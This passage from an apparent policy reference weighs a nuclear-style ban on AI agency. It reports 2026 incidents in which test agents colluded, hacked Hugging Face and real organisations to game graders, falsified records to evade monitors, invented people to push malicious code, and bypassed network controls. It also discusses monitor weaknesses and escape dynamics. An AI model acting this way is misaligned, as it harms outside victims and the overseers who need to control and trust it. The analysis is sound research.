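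Tests can also miss problems that no agent is trying to hide. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes limited internal use of a model trained to work for long periods. The company saw new kinds of failure that its tests before release had not caught, and it paused access to the model while it built better tests. A persistent model has more chances to do something unwanted, and a short test covers only the beginning of a long task.

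### The July intrusion into Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can turn a software flaw into a working attack. It launched tens of thousands of agents, each of which was supposed to work alone and without internet access. METR, an independent evaluator of AI models, and Redwood Research, a safety research group, sent three people to OpenAI's offices to study what happened. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents found a way to leave messages for one another and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them went on to attack Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets.

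The agents were trying to pass their test. Some of the tasks were impossible, which neither OpenAI nor the people who wrote the test had intended. OpenAI found that 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any model, and that these made up 93 percent of the tasks the agents discussed. The agents worked out how to produce the correct answers without doing the tasks, but they expected the automatic marker to read the record of their work and reject answers obtained improperly. According to Wijk and colleagues, they attacked Hugging Face mainly in the hope of learning how the marker worked. Wijk and colleagues understand that OpenAI had never set up such a check, so the agents could have handed in the answers they already had.

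The agents gained administrator-level access to several of Hugging Face's computer clusters within 13 hours of first running commands on its systems. They also took four private code repositories. OpenAI's own alarm came on 19 July, six days after the intrusion ended, and was about other activity inside its research network.

The agents acquired internet access, passwords, administrator rights and one another's help, all useful for many goals, roughly as Omohundro predicted. Their behaviour fits his claims about survival less well. Many agents volunteered for experiments that were likely to make them fail their own tasks, because the results would help the others, and some crashed their own runs. This was partly because other agents recruited those with little working time left or no hope of a valid score. Wijk and colleagues also found that agents were generally inclined to help "peers".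 In their written reasoning, agents recognised that the attack was unethical and outside their task, but they joined anyway.

Comparing OpenAI's two models helps to separate agency from capability. Most of the activity came from a research model about the same size as GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI sells. OpenAI had trained the research model to be persistent and to work with other agents. Agents running GPT-5.6 Sol also took part, and one reproduced a central step of the attack. Both models could evidently do at least some of the hacking, which suggests that persistence explains much of the difference in activity. The comparison is imperfect because the research model may also have been better at hacking.

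A later experiment gives stronger evidence. OpenAI compared how often a model tried to compromise systems outside its task when given the sparse instructions the company uses in research and when given the instructions and software of its commercial products. The rate could be more than a hundred times lower with the commercial setup. OpenAI calls the result preliminary and no outsider has repeated it, but if it holds, much of the danger came from how the company had set up the model.

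Coordination also mattered. Wijk and colleagues think that the group reached several results that no single agent of similar ability would have, however long it worked. Of the 533 agents that had used the message board for at least four hours when the attack began, more than 90 percent soon joined it. One agent gave out about a tenth of all the assignments. A rule that limited each agent separately would therefore have missed part of the problem, as it would with Drexler's connected services.

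The investigators had only six days at OpenAI and more material than they could read, so they relied heavily on AI systems, which they describe as often unreliable, to analyse it. The agreed scope did not cover whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. One of the investigators, writing on the blog Planned Obsolescence, called the incident a "major warning shot" and feared that it might be the last. Adrien Carreira of Hugging Face, quoted by Fortune (2026), said the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and was fairly cautious as it explored what it could do.

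### Breaches in other tests

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own test runs. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 30 July 2026) describes six runs in which Anthropic's models gained unauthorised access to the systems of three real organisations. Anthropic had told the models they were in a simulation with no internet access, but because of a misunderstanding with a contractor, the test machines were connected. The models treated the real systems they found as part of the exercise.

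Three models were involved, and they reacted differently to signs that their targets were real:

- Claude Opus 4.7, the oldest, recognised in all four of its runs that it had reached a real company, and carried on. In two of them it reasoned that the company must be part of the exercise.
- Claude Mythos 5 noted early on that its plan would be a real attack if the internet were real. It then argued itself back into believing in the simulation, and published malicious software that ran on 15 real systems.
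- An unreleased research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one. It stopped when it concluded that the target was real.

Anthropic found no evidence of a model pursuing a goal of its own and considers the incidents closer to an operational failure than to a failure of alignment. That is fair for the research model but harder to accept for Opus 4.7, which had the relevant fact and continued anyway. Anthropic is cautiously encouraged that its newest model behaved best, but six runs of three different exercises can't establish a trend.

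The breaches also bear on Cohen and colleagues' argument, in which an agent behaves well because it suspects a test. Mythos 5 was convinced that it was in a test and behaved badly for that reason, so the test revealed something that a more suspicious model would have concealed. Anthropic learned this only because the test was unsafe, since the same conduct inside a properly sealed simulation would have looked like a good solution to the exercise.

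AISI's *Incident Report* (August 2026) describes a test in which the institute deliberately gave agents internet access. Seven models attempted a hacking challenge in a simulated network, in 122 runs in total, with the developers' filters off. In 10 runs an agent acted against real people or organisations, and AISI counted 19 such actions. In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a public software project. Without being instructed to deceive anybody, it invented several people to press the project's maintainer to accept the code, but the maintainer refused.

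According to AISI, errors in the instructions sometimes led the agents to think that no legitimate solution existed, but some agents misbehaved even when they had everything they needed. AISI does not yet know to what extent the agents believed the scenario was fictional. *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges* (Schneier 2026), by the security writer Bruce Schneier, quotes the findings and calls such misbehavior "genie behavior", presumably after the genie who grants a wish to the letter but ignores what the wisher intended.

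### Whether a tool or a weaker agent could have done the same

| Incident | What agency supplied | What capability supplied |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face | Persistence on impossible tasks, tools, cooperation among hundreds of agents | Discovery of unknown software flaws and skill in combining them |
| Anthropic's three breaches | Internet access, the choice of targets, persistence in getting accounts | Little, since the models mostly used basic techniques |
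| AISI's test | Internet access, pursuit of the goal over many steps, the decision to deceive | Plausible code and plausible messages from invented people |

Without tools, none of these models could have carried out the attacks. A model that only returns text could have explained the steps to a person, but that person would have needed a reason to attack Hugging Face or a stranger's software project, and nobody involved in the tests had one. In the chemical weapons and persuasion cases, a person begins with an intention and the AI helps, whereas here the AI chose the victims. A ban on highly capable agents would address this danger directly.

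A person who does want to attack someone can use the same skill. OpenAI expects criminals and hostile states to deliberately use groups of agents, and considers this a near-term threat. Tools would help such attackers too, but their attacks would be slower because people would have to carry out every step.

A weaker agent could have caused some of the harm. Anthropic's models got in through weak passwords and unprotected entry points, and an older model did the most damage. A much weaker agent probably could not have carried out the Hugging Face attack, which depended on flaws that nobody had reported. AISI's results suggest that the choice of model matters. Mythos 5 misbehaved in 9 of its 43 runs and GPT-5.6 Sol in 1 of 35. The other five models did not misbehave in any of their 44 runs, though so few runs can't rule out a rate of several percent. Those five may have been less skilled, less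 persistent or better behaved, and the results don't show which.

The more serious harms seem to have required both agency and considerable skill, which fits Aguirre's proposal to ban a combination of properties. A weak agent with open internet access can still do damage, but ordinary defences stop much of it.

Developers can also reduce an agent's autonomy while leaving its tools and abilities intact. OpenAI offers a mode in its coding product in which a second model reviews an agent's riskier steps and either blocks them or asks the user. In early experiments, the reviewer would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each of the Hugging Face runs that OpenAI rechecked. This check may be enough for an agent that does not try to evade the reviewer, but some of the July agents were already learning to falsify the records of their actions.

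### OpenAI's pause on tool use

OpenAI responded to these events partly by restricting agency. Immediately after the July incident, it paused runs of its most advanced models in research clusters if the runs could execute code. It imposed a broader restriction in September, after a smaller incident.

On 20 September, an agent in training had to identify a person from clues in a blog post. OpenAI had given it a stored copy of the web and meant to keep it off the live internet. When its searches failed, it found a gap in the network controls and used it to question a public chatbot. Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) reports that the run should have stopped automatically but didn't. Staff stopped it manually about two and a half hours after someone acknowledged the alert.

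The agent did no reported harm, but OpenAI's safety case had assumed that the model could not reach the live internet and that monitoring would catch any attempt that succeeded. OpenAI halted the run and then paused "training, evaluation, and inference with tool-use (defined broadly) for our most capable models". It is unclear whether "with tool-use" also applied to training and evaluation. For inference, which means running a trained model, the restriction was almost the same as a tool-only regime's, because models could still answer questions but could not act.

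According to Business Standard, OpenAI said its training rewards already penalised this behaviour correctly. The agent did it anyway, which supports the premise about unintended goals. OpenAI decided not to resume training that model.

During the eleven-day pause, OpenAI had teams of agents try to break out of its research systems. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes the company as saying that the agents escaped their test environments, reached the live internet and found ways to communicate with agents that should have been isolated. They did not find an easy route to the internet that also hid their activity from OpenAI's monitors. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that OpenAI repaired the flaws and resumed training on 1 October with internet access blocked.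 The company announced this on 23 October.

OpenAI therefore treated agency as something it could allow again once it trusted the safeguards. A tool-only law would have permanently kept the tools away from the most capable models at every company. OpenAI's approach depends on how good the safeguards are, and the evidence on that is mixed. The day before the announcement, METR and Redwood Research reported weaknesses from a pilot review earlier in the year, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them that it had fixed every weakness affecting the safeguards on its products, but according to The Straits Times, the two organisations had not verified the repairs.

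## Harmless agency and the cost of forbidding it

A tool-only law would last much longer than OpenAI's eleven-day pause. Most of what agents do is harmless, and some of it is valuable, so a permanent ban would have to prevent enough harm to justify losing these harmless uses.

### Machines that already act alone

Machines that act without step-by-step direction are much older than modern AI. Autopilots have held aircraft on course since the 1910s. A thermostat switches a boiler on and off for years unattended, and a chess engine chooses its own moves and beats any human player.

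Thermostats, game-playing engines and autopilots all act on their own, and they are safe because they can affect little or because people understand them well. A thermostat can do only two things. A game-playing engine plans far ahead, but its moves change nothing outside the game. An autopilot could crash an aircraft, so engineers test it thoroughly for a narrow task and pilots can switch it off.

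A simple agent with more actions available to it can do real damage. In 2012 faulty software at Knight Capital, an American trading firm, sent the stock market a flood of unintended orders and lost the firm more than $400 million in under an hour. The regulator fined Knight for poor risk controls, but automated trading stayed legal.

### What people use agents for

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) looks at what newer agents do. It defines an agent as any AI system with tools that let it act, such as by running code or sending messages. The researchers sampled 998,481 tool calls (single actions such as editing a file) from the service other companies use to build products on Anthropic's Claude models. They had Claude rate each call from 1 to 10 for risk and for autonomy, then grouped similar calls and averaged their scores.

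Software engineering made up nearly half of the calls. Business analysis, customer service, sales, finance and online retail each made up a few percent at most. Only 0.8 percent of the actions appeared irreversible, and these need not be harmful, since Anthropic's example is an email to a customer. About 80 percent of the calls came from agents with at least one apparent safeguard, such as restricted permissions.

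Some of the groups with the highest scores for risk or autonomy show how far the two can diverge:

| Activity | Autonomy | Risk |
|---|---|---|
| Checking that computer systems are running | 8.0 | 1.1 |
| Sending meeting reminders | 7.6 | 1.7 |
| Trading cryptocurrency for profit | 7.7 | 2.2 |
| Showing patients' medical records to users who ask | 3.2 | 4.4 |
| Moving containers of reactive chemicals in a laboratory | 2.9 | 4.8 |
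| Hiding code that steals access keys in ordinary software | 8.0 | 6.0 |

A ban on high autonomy would stop the meeting reminders but permit the chemical handling. It would also stop the theft of access keys, although Anthropic thinks many of the riskiest calls came from security tests.

Anthropic sells these agents, and outsiders can't check its data. Its researchers could not read the conversations for privacy reasons, so they relied on Claude's ratings. They found that the ratings sometimes indicated human involvement where there was none, but were nearly always right when they indicated no involvement. Claude rated 73 percent of calls as involving a person, so at least about a quarter probably ran without one.

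Two choices in the method matter more for a ban. Anthropic left out activities that only a few customers carried out, which would include any rare and dangerous use. It also rated each call separately, and a series of harmless-looking calls can add up to an attack. The study is good evidence that most agent use is mundane, but it provides little evidence about the worst use.

Anthropic could follow whole sessions only in Claude Code, its own coding product. Half of the stretches Claude worked without stopping lasted under about 45 seconds. The longest one in a thousand grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 between October 2025 and January 2026. New users let Claude act without asking permission in about 20 percent of sessions, and users with 750 sessions did so in over 40 percent. The experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in about 9 percent of its turns compared with 5 percent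 for new users. They had apparently switched from approving each step to watching for trouble.

### What the agents are worth

Independent figures confirm that many programmers use agents. *Agentic Much?* (2026) searched 128,018 projects on GitHub, the main site for sharing code, for traces that coding agents leave, such as a credit as co-author. It estimates that 22 to 29 percent of the projects had adopted agents by 21 February 2026. An earlier version of the paper put the share at 16 to 23 percent.

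Large companies are also adopting agents. *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026) reports a McKinsey survey of 1,719 people in May and June. Among respondents at companies with revenue above $1 billion, 40 percent said their company was scaling up agents, up from 27 percent a year earlier, while the share at smaller companies stayed at 22 percent. Nearly a third of all respondents said their company had decided against buying a piece of software because it could build its own with coding agents.

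Eighty percent of the survey's respondents said AI had made them more productive, but only 37 percent credited it with any of their company's operating profit, about the same as the year before. Both answers concern AI in general, so the survey can't show what agents contribute. People are also poor judges of their own productivity.

Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, come closer because they separate agents from autocomplete, an earlier tool. They followed more than 100,000 GitHub developers across three kinds of product. Autocomplete suggests code as the developer types, interactive agents write and edit code while the developer works alongside, and autonomous agents complete a task on their own and return the finished work. They matched each new user with a similarly active developer from a year earlier, because so many developers now use AI that it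 is hard to find a fair comparison group in the same year.

Autocomplete raised the number of commits (saved batches of changes) by about 40 percent. Adding interactive agents brought the increase to 140 percent, and adding autonomous agents brought it to 180 percent. Releases, the versions that developers publish, rose by only about 10 percent with autocomplete and 30 percent with all three kinds of tool. The number of new apps in four large app marketplaces grew moderately, but the new apps' total use in the first three months after launch did not rise.

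Demirer and colleagues explain the gap by the human work between writing code and publishing it, above all reviewing. In their model, each stage combines the output of the stage before with fresh human effort, and neither can easily replace the other. With the values they fitted, and human effort held constant, one stage works roughly like this:

$$Y=\left(0.75\,X^{-3}+0.25\right)^{-1/3}$$

X is the factor by which a stage's input from the previous stage grows, and Y is the factor by which its output then grows. Autocomplete users wrote 3.28 times as many lines of code, so the formula predicts 1.54 times as many edited files, close to the 1.51 in the data. Y never passes 1.59 however large X gets, so even an unlimited supply of code would raise the next stage's output by no more than 59 percent, and later stages would shrink the gain further.

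The evidence on agents is still mixed. Demirer and colleagues cite a randomised trial from 2025 in which coding agents made experienced developers 19 percent less productive. Their own study is larger and covers newer products, but developers chose when to adopt them, and some may have done so just before a busy period. They also can't measure software quality well, and their results come from software, the field where generative AI has advanced furthest.

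Under a ban on coding agents that spared autocomplete, these developers would therefore have lost most of their extra commits and about two thirds of a modest gain in releases. The loss is real but much smaller than one would infer from the figures for code. It could grow, because agents are starting to take over later stages of the work.

### Why tools tend to become agents

The writer Gwern Branwen predicted in 2016 that this pressure would defeat any attempt to keep AI as a tool. *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* makes an economic argument and an argument about learning.

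The economic argument is that a person who must approve every step becomes the bottleneck. If a trader's approval takes half the time of each decision, even an infinitely fast program can only double the speed. The loss from requiring approval therefore grows as the AI improves. People can also start to make the results worse. In "advanced chess", where a human and a program play as a team, strong players at first chose most of the moves. By about 2007, Branwen says, human mistakes increasingly decided games, and some were as trivial as clicking on the wrong square. Customers also mostly want the result, and a person who asks for directions would usually prefer to be driven there.

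Branwen argues that a system learns faster if it can choose what to find out. Suppose a program must find the temperature between 0 and 1,000 degrees at which an alloy melts, to within a degree. If it can choose each test, it tries 500 first, then 250 or 750, and needs about ten tests. If the temperatures are chosen at random, it needs a thousand or more. Branwen's own example is AlphaGo, which reached professional strength by predicting human moves and became superhuman by playing against itself. He adds that an agent can always choose to just answer questions, so the best agent should be at least as good as the best tool, given enough data to learn when acting helps.

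The economic prediction has held up well. Branwen notes that YouTube replaced a system that predicted the next video with one that learned from the later effects of its recommendations. The lead researcher called it YouTube's largest improvement from a single launch in two years. Companies then gave chatbots tools and sold them as agents, and Claude Code's users stopped approving each step as they gained experience. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, from the website for Yudkowsky and Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, gives the same commercial explanation. But chatbots remain the more common product. 47 percent of McKinsey's respondents are scaling them up, compared with about 20 percent for agents.

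The evidence on learning is more mixed. Developers now train their leading models partly by trial and error on tasks, as Branwen would expect. But language models first gained their broad knowledge by predicting text that people had already written, without choosing what to learn. Branwen also defines action so broadly that it includes a network's choice of which part of a sentence to concentrate on. No tool-only law would forbid that, or AlphaGo's games against itself. The learning argument therefore gives less reason to expect tools to fall behind than the title of his essay suggests.

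His economic argument shows that a voluntary preference for tools would be unstable, since any company that switched to agents would gain. Supporters of a ban can use this as a reason to require tools by law. The argument doesn't show that agents benefit everyone. YouTube's system was better at steering viewers, and the company may have gained from this in ways that harmed them.

### When a blanket ban pays

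An example with invented numbers shows what the decision depends on. Suppose people run a billion agent sessions a year. A harmless session is worth $2 more than the same work done with a tool. One session in 100,000 does harm that a ban would have prevented, averaging $50,000.

The harm then averages $0.50 per session, so a ban would give up $2 per session to save $0.50, a net loss of $1.5 billion a year. The ban would break even only if about one session in 25,000 caused harm, four times the assumed rate.

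Now suppose agents could also cause a catastrophe costing $10 trillion, a little under a tenth of the world's yearly output. The ban pays if the yearly chance of catastrophe that it removes, multiplied by $10 trillion, exceeds the $1.5 billion it loses. That happens above 0.015 percent, or about 1 in 6,700. The answer changes with the value of the sessions and with how many of them the ban covers:

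| What the ban covers | Net value lost each year | Ban pays if it removes a yearly risk above |
|---|---|---|
| All agents, worth $2 a session | $1.5 billion | 1 in 6,700 |
| All agents, worth $20 a session | $19.5 billion | 1 in 510 |
| Only the most capable 1 percent of sessions, worth $40 each | $0.4 billion | 1 in 25,000 |

The last row assumes that all the catastrophic risk comes from that 1 percent. If so, the narrow ban gives the same protection as the first blanket ban and loses about a quarter as much value, even though it forbids the most valuable sessions.

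Everyday data can settle the first half of this sum but not the second, the risk of catastrophe. A million tool calls without a catastrophe would show, with 95 percent confidence, that the rate is below about three in a million calls, which is far too weak a limit when people make billions of calls. The absence of any catastrophe caused by an agent so far is stronger evidence, but those agents were weaker than the ones a ban is meant to stop. The 2026 incidents make the risk harder to dismiss, but the damage was repairable, and nobody can derive a yearly probability from them.

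A large enough loss can also make almost any ban look worthwhile. If the loss were a hundred times larger, a 1 in 670,000 chance of catastrophe would justify forbidding every agent. People could assign a chance that small to many technologies, so supporters of a ban need a reason to believe their figure, and so do opponents, who are in effect claiming that the chance is lower.

Peaceful nuclear explosions were easier to ban because they turned out to have almost no value. A ban was therefore worthwhile at almost any level of risk, even if it covered some harmless devices. The negotiators also acted before an industry existed, whereas a ban on agents would take away something that about a quarter of GitHub projects already use.

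### The reply that only a few agents would go

Aguirre can answer that his rule doesn't forbid most of this, because it allows agents that are narrow or weak. The only agents lost would be those that are both general and highly capable, which are in the last row of the table.

The Future of Life Institute's *Safety Standards Delivering Controllable and Beneficial AI Tools* (2025) sorts AI systems into tiers by how many of three properties (autonomy, generality and intelligence) they have to a high degree. A system with none faces no requirements. A system with one needs a safety audit before release, and a system with two needs a government-approved estimate of the risk of major harm. With all three, the developer must prove mathematically that people can control the system and switch it off. A separate limit on computing power would prohibit the largest systems.

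Self-driving cars and trading bots count as strongly autonomous under these standards, but neither would need the mathematical proof, while coding agents might. The Future of Life Institute rated OpenAI's o3 model as strong in both generality and intelligence in February 2025, and companies now run much stronger models on long tasks without supervision. Such an agent is strong in autonomy, generality and intelligence, and nobody can yet produce the proof for a large neural network. Coding agents, which do the largest share of the work in Anthropic's data, would therefore be among the first forbidden.

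A company could keep many of the benefits of agents by having a person work alongside the AI. Demirer and colleagues' figures suggest that this would sacrifice little for now, since autonomous agents added only 40 points to the 140 percent increase in commits that developers already had. They could not measure any effect of autonomous agents on releases, because those agents can't publish a release themselves. Anthropic warns against rules that require a person to approve every action, which it says would slow work without necessarily making it safer. Anthropic has a commercial interest in that view, but its data on experienced users give the view some support. A rule that required someone to be able to watch and intervene would be less of a burden, though it would do little about an agent that hides what it is doing.

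The larger loss can't be measured with current data, because the expert, general and fully autonomous systems that Aguirre wants to forbid outright might be far more valuable than today's agents. In *Keep The Future Human* he suggests that people "may lose surprisingly little" without them, since scientists with good tools could do most of the same work. He also says the benefits can wait, but waiting does not help people who die in the meantime of diseases that the systems might have helped to cure.

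## Which feature of AI, if any, corresponds to the bomb

Agency on its own is a poor match for the bomb. It comes in degrees, most of it is harmless, and people can do some of the worst things with AI that has very little agency. Aguirre would forbid agency only when it is combined with great generality and intelligence. In September 2026 he put AI that improves AI at the top of his list. A law could also target dangerous capabilities, whether or not the system acts on its own, or the loss of human control, however it happens. Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn, who wrote the AI Frontiers essay against the nuclear comparison, think AI as a general-purpose technology has no counterpart to the bomb.

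The table rates each candidate on the six tests of a workable ban, drawn from nuclear history. The ratings are this reference's own judgement. The last row represents the position of Horowitz and Kahn, who object to treating the whole technology like a weapon.

| Candidate | Harm lies in the thing itself | Few benign uses lost | Sharp threshold | Inspectors can tell it apart | Outsiders can detect it | Most of the feared harm needs it |
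|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear bomb | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, from reactors | Partly | Yes |
| Agency alone | No | No | No | Partly | No | Partly |
| Autonomy, generality and intelligence together | Probably | Disputed | No | Partly | Partly, for now | Partly |
| Dangerous capability | Partly | No | No | Partly | No | Yes |
| Loss of human control | Yes | Yes | Unknown | No | Perhaps too late | Partly |
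| AI that improves AI | No | No | Perhaps | Partly | Partly | No |
| AI as a whole | No | No | No | Mostly | Partly | Yes, trivially |

No feature of AI is as good a target for prohibition as the bomb. Losing control of a powerful system resembles the bomb in being plainly harmful and having no benign uses, but it is an event, and a law has to forbid something that people build or do beforehand. Aguirre's combination is something people build, though it fits the harm less exactly. The nuclear negotiators never had to choose between a target that fits the harm and one that people build, because the device they banned was also the source of the harm.

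### Properties that are safe apart

In the simplest design for a nuclear bomb, a gun fires one piece of uranium into another. Each piece is too small to sustain a chain reaction, but together they are big enough to explode. The danger Aguirre wants to prevent also comes from a combination, when one system has autonomy, generality and intelligence in full. He would let companies sell AlphaGo, which has only intelligence, and a bidding bot, which has only autonomy.

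If the argument about loss of control is right, a system that combines Aguirre's three properties would be inherently dangerous, whoever owned it, so the combination does better than agency on the first test. But its threshold is less clear than the bomb's. A physicist can calculate the critical mass of uranium, whereas each of the three properties increases gradually, and nobody knows how much of them together is too much.

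A bigger difficulty is that assembly is the easy part of making a uranium bomb, so nuclear inspectors concentrate on tracking the enriched uranium. The last step is easy in AI too, since a simple loop turns a question-answering model into an agent. To copy the nuclear solution, governments would have to control capable general models even when nobody had made them into agents, but those are the tools that a tool-only regime is meant to leave on the market. Aguirre goes some way towards this with his limits on computing power and his call to manage the strongest passive systems. The more he relies on such measures, the less his scheme depends on whether a system is an agent.

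### A dangerous capability

If the ban applied to a capability, such as being able to guide someone through making a nerve agent, it would cover both question-answering systems and AI agents. It would address a poisoning planned with a chatbot as well as a break-in by AI agents skilled at hacking. No other narrow candidate covers as much of the feared harm.

But the same capability also does good. In *AI and the A-bomb*, Klyman and Piliero (2024) could find no "mode" that separates harmful AI systems from the rest. Besides the drug-design example, they mention software that helps businesses write mass emails and could just as easily fill a network of fake accounts with disinformation. A government can seize a centrifuge, but it cannot recall a capability once a developer has openly released the model.

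Horowitz and Kahn object instead that AI is one of several things that make it easier for countries to acquire weapons of mass destruction. Another is having more people with physics doctorates, and "we don't regulate advanced degrees like we do weapons". The comparison is fair for countries, which can train physicists anyway. It is less convincing for small groups, since a physicist takes years to train and may refuse to help, while any number of people can consult the same model immediately. In June 2025, Horowitz and Kahn also thought it uncertain whether such risks were real. Anthropic judged a year later that Mythos 5 had reached the company's first threshold for chemical and biological weapons, which makes that doubt harder to hold.

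A ban on a capability would resemble the controls on nuclear materials more than the ban on bombs. Governments would need a list of dangerous capabilities, a test for each, and rules on who may use a model that passes. Someone would also have to choose the passing mark, and Anthropic's uncertainty over its second threshold suggests this is hard even for the company that built the model.

### AI that improves AI

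In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good suggested that a machine better than any person at every intellectual task could design still better machines, and that an "intelligence explosion" would follow. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* distinguishes three feedback loops that could drive one, in which AI improves AI software, chip design, or the industry that produces chips.

Outsiders could detect some self-improvement loops more easily than others. A company could run the software loop on chips it already owns, and its data centres would look much the same from outside. A loop that included factories would need a huge building programme. Forethought expects that version to draw in countries with a strong industrial base and light regulation, such as China and the Gulf states.

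As a target for restriction, self-improvement resembles uranium enrichment more than the bomb, because it hurts nobody directly and the worry is about what it produces. A government could restrict it as a precursor (an activity that leads towards the prohibited form), but would have to say how much help from AI is too much, since some programmers already use coding agents to write AI software. Much of the feared harm also doesn't require self-improvement. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face without improving themselves first, and a system doesn't need to be self-improving to help someone plan a poisoning.

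Its advantage over the other candidates is that it might have a sharp threshold, for a reason that comes from the physics of chain reactions.

### Agency as the chain reaction

A reactor and a bomb both run on a chain reaction, which is steady in a reactor and runaway in a bomb. If AI has a similar structure, then agency corresponds to the chain reaction, which the legal and illegal devices share, and the bomb corresponds to agency that people can't control. Several writers have published parts of this comparison, but the pairing of agency with the chain reaction is this reference's own.

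Turing (1950) compared minds with atomic piles, an early name for nuclear reactors. He thought most human minds were below critical size, so that an idea put into one produces on average less than one idea in reply. In the few above it, a single idea may grow into a whole theory. He asked whether a machine could be made "supercritical" too. He was discussing creativity, not danger, and he did not present the passage as a convincing argument.

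Yudkowsky's *Cascades, Cycles, Insight* (2008) turned the comparison into a warning by retelling the start of the first nuclear reactor. On 2 December 1942, under the stands of a sports field at the University of Chicago, Enrico Fermi's team slowly pulled a control rod out of a pile of graphite and uranium. Whether the reaction would grow depended on k, the average number of further fissions that each fission causes. Fermi had calculated that the pile would reach k = 1 between its 56th and 57th layers. The reaction dies away at k = 0.9994 and keeps growing at 1.0006, the value he reached that afternoon. It doubled every two minutes for 28 minutes, to about 16,000 times its starting level, before he shut it down. Yudkowsky suggested asking what k is for an AI that improves itself, where k would be the average number of further improvements that each improvement leads to. He called the analogy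 inexact, because a program can't make the same improvement to the same line of code twice.

Muehlhauser and Salamon (2012) offer the closest published version of the contrast between a controlled and an uncontrolled reaction. They wrote that an uncontrolled intelligence explosion could destroy everything people value, while a controlled one would benefit humanity enormously.

Fermi could stop his pile by hand because the reaction grew slowly. About 0.65 percent of the neutrons from fission come out late, many by several seconds. At k = 1.0006 the reaction could not grow without these late neutrons, so their delay slowed it down. One doubling at that value takes ln 2 / 0.0006, or about 1,155 generations. In a graphite pile, a generation of prompt neutrons (those that come out at once) lasts roughly a thousandth of a second, so if all the neutrons had been prompt, the reaction would have doubled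 about every second. Once k is more than 0.65 percent above 1, the prompt neutrons sustain the growth alone, and nobody can react in time. Yudkowsky and Soares, in *The Tale of Chicago Pile-1* on their book's website, call this the margin between a useful reactor and one that explodes. A reactor that crosses it wrecks itself, but releases far less energy than a bomb, where k is close to 2.

Human approval may slow AI enough for people to control it, as delayed neutrons do for the chain reaction in a reactor. A coding agent that needs someone's permission to publish its work can't get far ahead of that person. An agent that can take every step itself, including getting hold of passwords and more computers, works at its own speed. OpenAI's agents had finished with Hugging Face days before OpenAI's alarm went off. On this reading, a law should permit agency, as it permits chain reactions, but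 require enough slow human steps to give people time to intervene.

Part of this might be measurable. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 100 copies of an agent escape onto the internet and each runs for ten days on average before somebody shuts it down. If a copy starts a new one every 12.5 days, k is 10/12.5 = 0.8, and the outbreak dies out after about 500 copies. If it starts one every eight days, k is 1.25, and the tenth generation has about 930 copies. In that second case, defenders who found copies twice as fast would reduce k to about 0.63 and end the outbreak. So k would depend on the agent's surroundings as well as on the agent. The same is true of plutonium, since a lump that is safe by itself can go critical when surrounded by material that reflects neutrons. An inspector who examined only the model therefore could not determine k.

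For AI in general, though, nobody can do what Fermi did. He knew in advance where the threshold was and what would happen if the pile went past it. Yudkowsky and Soares tell the story mainly to make this point, and they think people are very far from being able to model AI even a fraction as well. A uranium pile is also simpler to measure, because its size and layout set k and the neutrons multiply without changing either. If AI improved itself, each gain in intelligence could alter the rate of the next, so even a correct measurement would soon be out of date. Some of OpenAI's agents were also learning to falsify the records of their actions, and nothing in a uranium pile interferes with measurement in that way.

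The word "uncontrolled" causes another problem, because in the Treaty of Tlatelolco it describes the release of energy, which nothing holds back once it begins. Until then, the bomb stays under its owner's control. Klyman and Piliero note that the US even shared the technology of permissive action links, code locks that prevent unauthorised use of a weapon, with the Soviet Union. An AI system that escapes its owner is more like a reactor accident than a bomb, and the NPT does not deal with reactor accidents.

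Governments license nuclear plants. An operator has to satisfy a regulator that a plant is safe before starting it up, and some researchers want the same for AI. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 studies that draw lessons for AI from the nuclear field. In one of them, Wasil and colleagues propose that developers should have to show that their activities keep certain risks below thresholds set in advance. Reactor engineers can do this with calculations and tests, but the makers of the most capable agents can't at present, so a strict regulator would refuse them a licence and the licensing system would work as a ban until the science improved. Aguirre's demand for mathematical proof would have much the same effect.

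### A hostile actor that nobody wields

Some campaigners for a ban think the nuclear comparison makes AI look too safe. Alex Sobel, a Labour member of the British Parliament, argues in PoliticsHome's *Britain should lead a global ban on superintelligent AI* that no country could own and use a superintelligence as it does a weapon. He calls such a system "a threat actor in its own right", as dangerous to the country that built it as to any other. Andrea Miotti, founder of the campaign group ControlAI, draws the same distinction in the online magazine Persuasion. He says governments organise international security on the assumption that people control the most dangerous weapons and decide whether to kill with them.

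*Won't AI differ from all the historical precedents?*, on the same website as the Chicago story, lists ten ways in which superintelligence would be harder to manage than nuclear weapons. For example, a superintelligence, unlike a bomb, might decide that it doesn't want an owner. A laboratory that made one could also have 100,000 copies in use a week later, which is not possible with a bomb.

Shulman (2011) made an early form of the argument, which is that the bomb and AI differ in when the danger arises. A bomb is mainly dangerous when someone uses it, although Manhattan Project scientists did consider whether a test might set off a reaction in the atmosphere that would kill everyone. Shulman thought that developing AI is itself a source of danger. The break-in at Hugging Face offers some support for that, since the agents were in a test and OpenAI had not released the model behind most of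 the activity.

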